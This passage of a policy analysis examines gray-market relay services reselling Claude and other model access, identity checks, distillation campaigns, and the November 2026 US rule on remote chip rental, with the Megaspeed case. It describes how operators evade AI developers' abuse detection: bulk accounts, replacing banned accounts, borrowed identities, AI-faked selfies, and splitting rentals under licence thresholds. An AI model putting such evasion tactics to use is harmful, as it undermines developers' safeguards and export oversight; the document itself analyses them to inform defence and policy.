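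Both accounts may be right about different parts of the traffic. A relay service with thousands of ordinary customers would mix their requests with a laboratory's even if it wasn't trying to hide anything. Qian's description fits the 20,000-account network better than the idea that somebody built it for three laboratories, but it doesn't explain the metadata that led Anthropic to particular researchers.

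Few people run the whole business from end to end. Qian describes these participants:

- merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk;
- suppliers of foreign phone numbers and payment cards;
- programmers who study Anthropic's software to find out how it detects abuse;
- relay operators, who spread requests over a pool of accounts and replace those that Anthropic bans;
- smaller resellers, who buy access wholesale and sell it on shopping sites such as Taobao.

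This makes the market hard to shut down. When a developer bans one operator's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Chinese law also forbids unregistered AI services, but the authorities seldom punish small ones.

Matt Lenhard described a similar picture in an investigation for Vectoral, which skybrian quotes at length in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate schemes and a directory that held a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relay services that he tracked together had 3.6 million visits a month. One customer can account for many of these visits, since someone who logs in every working day makes more than 20 a month. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum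 thread.

Okta's July 2026 investigation is useful because it drew on more than what traders said. Two English-language services had accidentally exposed how many users they had, and each had fewer than 1,000. Okta thinks the Chinese services are more numerous and much larger.

### Prices

Qian found that relay services usually charged one yuan for tokens officially priced at one dollar. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers charge by the token.) At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly 14% of the official price. One service that Okta examined said it charged 5-15%.

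Lenhard's example is much cheaper. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), less than 2% of the official price. The quoted article describes this as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but the price works out to 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit, so the author seems to have mixed up the currencies. The offer may also not be genuine, given how low the advertised price is.

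Buyers on relay services can't easily tell which model is answering them. Qian reports that researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center tested 17 of these services and found widespread substitution of cheaper models. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while the real model scored about 84%. Some relay traffic therefore never reaches a frontier model, so the size of the market overstates how much access buyers get to restricted models.

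Operators may also make money by selling records of their customers' questions and the answers, all of which pass through the operators' computers. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from selling these records for AI training, but she could not verify that this happens systematically or identify any buyers. If it does, a laboratory could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests itself, and Anthropic would see only programmers asking for help with their code.

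### Where an ID check would help

Relay services get cheap access by several routes, and an identity check on the account holder would affect these routes very differently. The routes below come from Qian, Lenhard and Okta.

| Source of cheap access | Effect of checking the account holder |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts registered in bulk for free credit | Large, if each account needs a different person |
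| Accounts that pay with stolen cards | Large, if the name on the ID must match the card |
| Discounts for students and start-ups | Small, unless the check also covers eligibility |
| Free credit from a cloud platform | None, unless the platform makes the check |
| Unused allowance bought from real customers | Small, because a real customer can pass |
| One flat-rate subscription split among many users | Small, because one real person can pass |
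| Customer-service chatbots that answer any question | None, because the account belongs to an honest company |

Amazon offered new customers $100 in cloud credit, with another $100 for completing certain tasks, and Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000. One service openly told its customers that it pooled accounts holding Amazon's credit and sent customers' requests through those accounts. Anthropic could verify everyone who signs up on its own website and still serve these requests, because they arrive through another company's platform.

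Even if a model developer has verified a shop correctly, a relay service can misuse the shop's support chatbot. If the chatbot will answer questions about anything, the service can send its own customers' requests through it and leave the shop with the bill. Lenhard expects more of this as Anthropic and others introduce identity checks, and wrote that the abuse "will just move somewhere else". He called this a hunch, and it is too early to say whether he is right.

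### What the developer can see

When a request comes through a relay service, a developer such as Anthropic sees the service's network address and the account it used, but not who typed the request or where that person lives. It can't connect several requests from the same person, or ban that person and expect the ban to last. But Anthropic's computers still produce the answer, so it can read the request and refuse it, just as it could if the user had a verified account. Qian therefore overstates the problem by arguing that the relay operator, not the developer, controls how the model runs for these users.

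Resale matters most for work that someone can divide into harmless-looking parts. A relay service may send each part through a different account, even if the user didn't arrange this. Each account may also carry requests from dozens of other people, so banning it cuts off all of them, and the developer learns little about any one.

### Other people's faces

A live selfie is meant to stop someone who has only a stolen document. Qian reports that criminals get around it by using AI to make false IDs and imitate a face on camera, and that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the check. The recruits' documents and faces are genuine, so they are fronts, like an American who buys an ad with a foreign sponsor's money.

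The claim about recruitment is plausible but thinly supported. Qian attributes it to informal conversations and desk research, and does not describe a particular person who verified a Claude account for somebody else. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* repeats her findings, and its editors note that she relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Okta also cites her work for its account of the Chinese market. Neither article adds independent evidence that the trade in identities exists.

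Qian's best precedent is Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove they are human. Traders sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each. If a Claude identity cost the same, the effect on relay services would depend on the kind of account they used. Anthropic has offered new API customers $5 of free credit, and nobody would pay $30 for that. Amazon's $100 credit is also a bad bargain, since a service that sells at 5-15% of the official price would earn only $5 to $15 from it.

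A single $30 payment for an identity would hardly matter to someone reselling a $200 monthly subscription, because the subscription's allowance would cost far more at API prices and the seller can divide it among several customers every month. If identities cost $30, universal checks would probably put free-credit traders out of business but have little effect on subscription sharers.

Anthropic does not check every account, so most have avoided even that cost. Qian ended her article by saying she was lucky that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the ID check, through a connection that made her appear to be in Singapore.

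### Caught by identity or by behaviour

Anthropic's February report attributes none of its discoveries to an identity document. Shared payment methods, the kind of information a customer check collects, helped connect some of DeepSeek's accounts, but the other clues came from how people used the accounts. The ID and selfie check did not exist yet, so its absence from the report is not evidence against it.

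Anthropic has found other networks by comparing conversations. It used Clio, its system for spotting patterns across many accounts, to identify a group of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and then banned them. Okta reports that Anthropic also built a tool to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but planned to remove it because it had developed other methods.

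An identity check can contribute to a ban. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed reasons someone might lose an account after verifying, including being under 18 or having signed up from a place Anthropic does not serve. An ID shows a person's age and can strongly suggest where they live. Neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's gives the number of people who failed a check, so outsiders can't compare the results with those of behavioural detection.

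Covert influence is harder to detect that way than distillation because it needs far fewer requests. If Doppelganger's operators had used an AI model to write the 8,000 ads that researchers collected, with one exchange per ad, they would have needed only 12 accounts at the average rate per account in Anthropic's report. They would have needed 120 accounts for ten drafts of each ad. A developer looking for tens of thousands of similar requests could easily miss that, and a request for a short slogan about energy prices looks like ordinary marketing.

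The content can still expose a small operation. A tip from OpenAI led Meta to the International Burke Institute, the invented think tank, when it had hardly any followers. An AI developer can therefore spot a covert campaign before it has an audience, although the tip does not show whether OpenAI recognised the users or what they were writing.

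## Customer checks on rented compute

Anthropic caught the distillation campaigns largely by comparing requests. A data centre that rents out chips has no requests to compare, so it has to rely more on knowing who the customer is. US officials and researchers proposed several versions of this check from 2023 onwards. The version the government adopted in November 2026 depends mainly on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

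### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In their October 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make compute providers follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. The rules were meant to support export controls and to help the government find out who was training the most capable models, early enough to respond to a sudden advance. Providers would keep records on customers who rented more than a set amount of compute and report the high-risk ones. Officials would adjust that amount over time so that the rules covered frontier developers but not ordinary businesses.

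Egan and Heim argued that rental is easier to control than chip sales. A seller has little control over who uses a chip once it has crossed a border, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can cut the customer off in the middle of a job. The argument is strong when the provider knows who the customer is and has to follow the rules. Many providers are outside the United States, so Egan and Heim also called for international cooperation.

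The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The identity check applied to small customers as well as large ones, so it would have been much more work than the scheme Egan and Heim proposed.

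The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI reporting duty. The identity check was based on an older order, which stayed in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page lists no final version between July 2025 and November 2026. The bureau leaves some rules off that page, so this isn't conclusive, but the proposal seems dormant.

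### Diversion and rental

Chip diversion means obtaining chips for one declared user or place and then passing them to another that would have needed a licence. For example, a server bought for a data centre in Malaysia is sent on to Shenzhen. With remote rental, the server stays in Malaysia and an engineer in Shenzhen logs in to it.

Diversion breaks US export law. Since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

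Rental was generally lawful until November 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, long before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries could rent chips that they could not freely buy. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. Under those rules, a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy H100 chips for a Malaysian data centre, but could rent the same chips from a Singaporean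 owner without one. BIS said the new rule was meant to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments.

The legality of older rentals is not entirely settled. In the new rule, BIS makes assertions about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote customers were lawful, but Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

### The rule of 19 November 2026

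The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad, an exporter has to work through five questions.

1. Are these chips powerful enough for the controls to apply?
2. Will the data centre give access to them, directly or indirectly, to a company that has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does?
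3. Will that access exceed 12,000,000 units of total processing performance?
4. Does the exporter have "knowledge" of this?
5. Is the computing for something other than a commercial recommender system?

If the answer to all five is yes, the exporter needs a licence. BIS decides each application case by case, so this is not a ban.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely true, and officials can infer it when a company ignores warning signs or deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking who its customers are. It is in a much better position if it asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies, so its legal risk depends heavily on which questions BIS considers sensible.

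According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. This duty is wider than the test for a licence. If Chinese investors own 40% of a Singaporean start-up and nobody else owns more than 10%, the data centre has to look into the 40% stake, but the start-up may have no parent company and so may not need a licence.

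Looking up a parent company is far easier than establishing the nationality of every user, which the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would have required. The lookup works well for a subsidiary that is open about its owner, but badly for a front without a Chinese owner, just as an ownership register would not have revealed the donors that American nonprofits hid. The rule covers indirect access, so it applies to a Singaporean company that rents chips in its own name and passes the access to a Chinese laboratory. But the data centre would have to discover this from payments, contracts or login records, because the company's registration papers would show only Singaporean owners.

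The chip count covers "linked data centres" as well as single ones. Data centres are linked if they are networked to work as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. If the limit applied to each data centre separately, an operator could put 500 H100s for the same customer in each of three neighbouring buildings and stay under it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

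Unrelated operators don't have to add their figures together. On a plain reading, a company that rented 700 H100s from each of five operators would be below the limit with each, and none of the five would know about the other rentals. The company could not easily train one large model that way, because training needs fast connections between the chips, but it could still run finished models for its users or carry out many smaller experiments.

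The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for Japanese customers and two years later starts renting them to a Chinese customer above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. This improves on checking a customer only once, at the start. But operators have to notice when a customer changes ownership, and the customer may have little reason to tell them.

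Operators that were already supplying such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is to its future purchases, because the chips it already has are often in a country where US agents can't simply seize them. That should matter a great deal to a company that needs new chips every year or two, but much less to one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

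The exemption for recommender systems covers software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS decided this software did not pose the same threat to national security. To apply the exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is computing, which it usually can't see. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and develops language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. The operator may have to accept the customer's description, as Meta accepted advertisers' own declarations about whether their ads were political. Usage records should help a little, because a large training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for shopping recommendations rises and falls with the number of shoppers.

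### Countries on the route

Under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will be diverted elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The government can add countries to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further export controls.

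Smugglers can respond by using a sixth country until the government adds it. A data centre that rents to Chinese customers can't avoid the rental rule by moving, because the rule applies in every foreign country. Meta's advertiser checks in Taiwan didn't cover other countries, and the scam ads it blocked there ran elsewhere.

The rental rule has a large geographical gap because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia seems to fall outside it, since those chips never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to know who that customer was. The November rule also requires no check on American or Japanese customers with harmful plans, whom Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered if they rented enough compute.

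At the same time, the United States is willing to sell some of these chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. A Chinese company could receive permission to own an H200 in Shanghai while a data centre in Kuala Lumpur was still waiting for permission to rent one to the same company. There is a case for treating sales and rentals alike, and case-by-case review allows that, but officials have to make consistent decisions.

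### What 12,000,000 means in chips

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and addition count separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip can usually handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives a similar score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

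The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

TPP of one H100 = 2 × 494.7 × 16 = about 15,830

12,000,000 / 15,830 = about 758

A customer with 758 H100s is therefore just under the limit, and one more would put it over. The same calculation gives these results for other Nvidia chips, based on the company's published speeds.

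| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,830 | 759 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 |

The A100 barely qualifies as a controlled chip. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the main category starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, though some chips with a lower TPP also qualify if their performance is high relative to their area.

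TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, and it runs many large models noticeably faster. A customer serving a finished model to users would do better to use its allowance on H200s.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. The same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 758 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 on rented chips without anyone needing a licence, though it would need more time for the experiments that come before a final run. V3 was impressive two years ago, but frontier models now take far more computing power, and 758 H100s would be poorly suited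 to training one.

The executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 had asked owners to report only computing clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The new limit is more than 130 times lower. That seems reasonable for a rule that requires a licence only for customers whose parent companies are in particular countries. If the limit applied to every customer, it would cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

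The limit applies to capacity but not to how long a customer uses it. A customer could run 758 H100s all year and get more than twice the computing that V3's final run needed. BIS will also have to revise the limit as chips improve, or customers will reach it with fewer and fewer chips. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim had asked for a threshold that officials would keep adjusting.

### Megaspeed

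Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. The United States and Singapore have investigated it. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no authority has found that it broke export rules, according to *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and became Megaspeed International in March 2023. That November it became an official Nvidia cloud partner for the Asia Pacific region, according to a letter from Nvidia on Megaspeed's website. Late that year Alice Huang, who controlled the company, transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another company registered in Singapore.

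Honest companies often change their names and reorganise their shareholdings. But a supplier that checked the owner in the summer of 2023 would have had outdated information by the new year. One that checked later would have found that the owner was a company, Swiftdata, when it might have expected a person, and would have had to look up Swiftdata's owners too.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Department of Justice gave these dates in a joint statement with the Commerce Department but did not explain Nvidia's decision. The request for records probably prompted it, since Nvidia acted within weeks of the request and about 19 months after the partnership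 began.

Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang, who was its chief executive. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The joint statement gives no result for the inspection and refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of charges against the company.

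Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six people linked to the company, and has complained that it received only "limited" help from the United States. A chip maker learns where its servers are going mostly from what the buyer declares, so a false declaration can defeat a customer check even if the buyer's identity is genuine.

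### The Apex prepayment

Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In return, Apex received a claim on some of those companies' assets. The source said such arrangements were common between data centres and their customers.

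The figure comes from one unnamed person, and nobody has published how much of the money went to Megaspeed. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, even 1% of the prepayment would rent about 2,400 H100s for a year, three times the new limit. If Apex made such a deal today for controlled chips, the data centre would almost certainly need a licence, unless the work qualified as a recommender system.

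The claim on assets complicates the distinction between renting chips and owning them. The *Financial Times* reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, had pledged its entire business to Apex. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, presumably in large part servers. If Megaspeed had failed to deliver and Apex had taken over the business, Apex might have come to own the chips it was renting, and ownership by a company with a Chinese parent has required a licence since 2023. There is no report that this happened. A customer check that covered only shareholders would have missed the pledge, although it appeared in the companies' public filings.

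Suppose a careful supplier had put a bank's three questions to Megaspeed in 2024.

- **Who is the customer?** The answer was a real company with nine years of history and an earlier name that anyone could find in Singapore's business filings.
- **Who owns it?** The answer was Swiftdata, and then whoever owned Swiftdata. If the chain had ended with a parent company in China, sales of advanced chips would have needed a licence.
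- **What is the account for?** Megaspeed could have answered that it rented computing power to companies including a subsidiary of Alibaba. Under the rules of the time, that was not a reason to refuse.

A supplier could have asked all three questions, received honest answers and still sold the chips. Under the November rule, the supplier would have to stop after the third answer and ask for a licence.

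None of these questions would have settled whether any chips had gone to China. Inspectors would have had to compare the serial numbers of the chips delivered with those in the racks, and repeat the check from time to time, because a server can be moved the day after an inspection. US agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore, but at least some of its equipment was probably in Malaysia. Such an inspection would also find nothing wrong with rented chips that stayed in place, whoever was using them.

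### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and four other companies to its Entity List. Companies on this blacklist can't receive goods covered by US export rules without a licence, which BIS refuses by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS did not say any chips had been diverted, nor did it identify any chips or sites.

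BIS can blacklist a company because of a risk, without the proof a court would need. It can therefore act before a criminal case is finished, but the listing is weak evidence of what Megaspeed did. Megaspeed said it had conducted "legitimate and lawful business". It says the reports about it lack verifiable evidence, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate them. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted chips subject to US restrictions, and promised to challenge the listing by all legal means.

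Suppliers have good reason to take the list seriously. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of goods to a blacklisted company in China through its own Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and far larger than Taiwan's fines on Meta. But Applied Materials had made the shipments in 2021 and 2022, about four years before the penalty.

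The blacklist is weaker than the rental rule on ownership. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones, and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. Six weeks later BIS suspended that change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, the listing automatically covers only the companies it names. Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Australia and the United States, but none of the seven listed companies has an address in either country.

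## What the advertising record predicts for AI identity checks

Getting past an identity check costs money, which deters only people who expect to gain less than they would pay. The price of fake accounts and borrowed identities therefore gives a rough idea of whom a check on AI users would stop.

### What evasion adds to the price

Suppose a usable account costs *c*, including the phone number, the borrowed or forged identity and any failed attempts. On average it supports *q* requests before the developer bans it. Evasion then adds *c*/*q* to the price of each request. Let *g* be what the user gains per request, after paying the normal price, compared with the best alternative, such as a weaker model that needs no account. The check deters the user only if

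*c*/*q* > *g*

All the figures in this example are invented. The user gains 3 cents per request.

| Situation | Cost of account (*c*) | Requests before ban (*q*) | Added cost per request | Deterred? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $30 | 3,000 | 1 cent | No |
| ID check twice as expensive to beat | $60 | 3,000 | 2 cents | No |
| Bans twice as fast | $30 | 1,500 | 2 cents | No |
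| Both changes | $60 | 1,500 | 4 cents | Yes |
| Phone check only, very fast bans | $5 | 100 | 5 cents | Yes |

Halving the life of an account has the same effect as doubling its cost. But a stricter ID check inconveniences every customer, while faster bans affect only those the developer suspects, some of whom will be innocent. If a developer had a million customers, including 1,000 evaders, and wrongly banned 0.1% of the rest, it would ban 999 honest people. Facebook's political ad filter similarly flagged car dealers by mistake.

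Real prices are available for the weakest common check, a code sent by text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 vendors charged an average of $0.26 per code in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with codes from another. At 21%, a buyer needs nearly five codes per account, so *c* is almost five times the advertised price.

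Codes for the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation report would have cost about $6,200 at the American price. Borrowing an identity for each account at $30, the price of a Worldcoin iris scan, would have cost $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange. That is 115 times as much as the codes, but an AI laboratory would probably pay it, because it is only about an eighth of what the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

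Covert influence is even less sensitive to the price of an account. Doppelganger's operators paid Meta about $42 to show each ad, so spending another 4.5 cents to have an AI model write it would raise the cost by about 0.1%. But the $500 identities discussed earlier would have been a serious obstacle, because each throwaway page ran only about one ad, which makes *q* close to one.

The formula leaves out some costs and some income. Qian notes that when a relay service keeps switching accounts, its customers lose the large discount on text the model has recently processed, so faster bans cost them more than *c*/*q*. If relay operators also sell their customers' conversations, as some Chinese developers say they do, they can pay more for each account.

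Account prices alone are a poor measure of security. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* scored platforms partly by the price of the cheapest fake account on sale and partly by how hard it was to create one. Facebook scored best, but Doppelganger was buying ads there during the same period.

### Where AI access differs from advertising

AI developers have no public archive of requests, and few people would want one, because the requests include medical worries and unreleased software. Researchers therefore could not repeat the audit by Le Pochat and colleagues on an AI model. The public will hear about failures mainly from victims, leaks and the developers themselves, who decide what goes into their reports.

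An AI developer receives every request and can refuse it. This is a limited advantage over advertising, since Meta also received every ad before it ran and still approved 34 more copies of a Doppelganger cartoon in one weekend. But a long exchange with a model usually reveals more about someone's purpose than a picture with a slogan does, and the developer can refuse one request without closing the account.

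According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to retain no data. Google's cloud has a 90-day standard tier of abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Short retention protects customers' secrets but makes a slow campaign harder to reconstruct, because 30 days of logs would miss most of a pattern spread over six months.

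Large compute customers are easier to find than advertisers or ordinary AI users because there are few of them, and a big training run needs a building, a power supply and thousands of chips with serial numbers. But someone still has to look for them, and inspectors did not reach Megaspeed until about 19 months after it became an Nvidia partner.

Identity checks can't cover open-weight models, because anyone can download them. A user barred from a frontier model can often download something nearly as good, whereas a sponsor barred from Facebook ads has no downloadable substitute for Facebook's audience. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. An identity check on access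 to a new model's hacking abilities therefore gives defenders several months before open-weight models catch up.

As open-weight models improve, *g* falls, and more people will decide that evading a check isn't worth the trouble. A developer might then report fewer evasion attempts only because the same people have moved to a model that nobody monitors.

The potential harm from AI misuse varies much more between users than the harm from covert advertising. Suppose 1,000 sponsors try to run covert ads and ten people try to use a model to make a biological weapon. If a check stops 90% of each group, 100 sponsors still run their ads and one person still gets the weapon. Judging by the evidence on the Internet Research Agency, 100 covert ad campaigns probably have a small effect on an election, while one successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people. Stopping the other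 nine people is also far more valuable than stopping 900 sponsors, so an imperfect check may be well worth having. But a person who needs only 20 requests may finish before any ban, and $30 will not deter someone planning a mass killing, so the model's refusal to help that person matters far more than the price of an account.

AI developers have stronger commercial reasons to stop some kinds of abuse than others. Meta earned money from scam ads, but AI developers lose money when a competitor copies their models. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model. Developers also lose money to stolen cards and abused free credit. But a propagandist who pays full price is profitable, and the harm falls on other people. Developers will probably work harder to stop copying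 than to stop covert influence, unless regulators or bad publicity make covert influence cost them money too.

### Predictions for three kinds of customer

**Individual users.** If a developer required ID from everyone who used a capable model, confirmed misuse by individuals would probably fall by less than half. Advertiser verification in Taiwan reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The drop in AI misuse could be larger, because many casual offenders have little at stake, or smaller, because borrowing an identity is easy. Most of those deterred would be casual offenders and people who open accounts in bulk for free credit.

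A developer could test this prediction by introducing the check in some countries six months before others. It would be wrong if confirmed misuse fell by more than half in the early countries relative to the rest, stayed down for those six months, and did not move to accounts registered elsewhere. The developer would have to keep its detection methods the same, since better detection would make misuse seem to rise.

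**API resellers.** Relay services will keep selling access to genuine frontier models below the official price, but they will get more of that access from shared subscriptions and less from free credit. Chinese resellers usually charge about 14% of the official price. At that rate, a reseller with a $200 subscription has to sell usage officially priced at about $1,430 to recover its cost. If it also has to buy an identity for $30, the figure rises to about $1,640.

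- **Without the identity:** $200 / 0.14 = about $1,430
- **With the identity:** $230 / 0.14 = about $1,640

The ID check therefore makes the reseller's task about 15% harder if each identity lasts only a month, and less if it lasts longer. A ban after $500 of usage would make the subscription unprofitable with or without an ID check, unless the operator had other income.

The prediction would be wrong if access to the genuine model on the largest relay services cost at least the official price for six months after a developer began checking all its customers. Researchers would have to test which model each service was providing, because services that substitute a cheaper one can keep their prices low whatever the developer does.

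Without a licence, Chinese-owned companies will seldom rent far more computing power than the new US limit from a single operator. They will more often rent less than the limit from each of several operators, or rent through companies that have no Chinese parent. The cost of setting up such a front would not stop them. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13.3 million a year, so a front that cost $100,000, a figure made up for illustration, would add less than 1%. But if the operator noticed after a week and cut off access, the front would have added almost 40% to the rent paid, and the customer's training run would be interrupted.

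If several unlicensed rentals at more than ten times the limit each ran for a year before anyone noticed, that would refute the claim that size makes these customers traceable. Court cases or inspections might reveal such rentals by the end of 2028. Undiscovered rentals would not count against the claim, so finding none would support it only weakly unless officials had inspected a representative sample of data centres.

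### Remedies and their costs

A developer or a government can require every reseller to identify its own customers and cut off those who break the rules. This would help most with cloud platforms and gateways, which have contracts and reputations to lose, but it would add costs for honest businesses. At the $20 per check that one company quoted Meta, a gateway with 100,000 customers would pay $2 million, and a small gateway might close. A Chinese relay service that already violates the developer's terms would ignore the duty, and the developer could only punish it by banning its accounts faster.

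**Ownership checks.** Asking business customers who owns them would catch subsidiaries that don't hide their parent companies, and would give a developer grounds to act against those that lie. Like the bank rule, the check would miss nonprofits and fronts with no foreign owner. A company with one founder could answer in a single line, but a start-up with a dozen investment funds among its shareholders would need much longer. The check would therefore be reasonable for large API and compute customers, but a poor use of time for someone spending $20 a month.

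If providers don't share information about bans, a banned customer can use the same identity with another provider. A $30 identity that works with four providers costs $7.50 per provider. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect distillation.

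Competition law has limited this cooperation. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two House members introduced a bill to protect companies that share information about certain serious AI risks, including distillation by China. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, according to a Just Security article by writers from an institute that advised the sponsors and supports the bill. The bill would also protect agreements to delay a model's release, if the companies notified the Justice Department first.

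Critics worry that cooperation on safety will reduce competition. *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (Information Age, 2026) quotes Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, as saying that AI companies want "cartel-like policy". This concern applies much more to joint delays than to a shared list of stolen identities. With a shared list, however, one company's mistake could make someone lose access to every major model. Limiting the list to confirmed fraud and giving people one place to appeal would reduce that risk.

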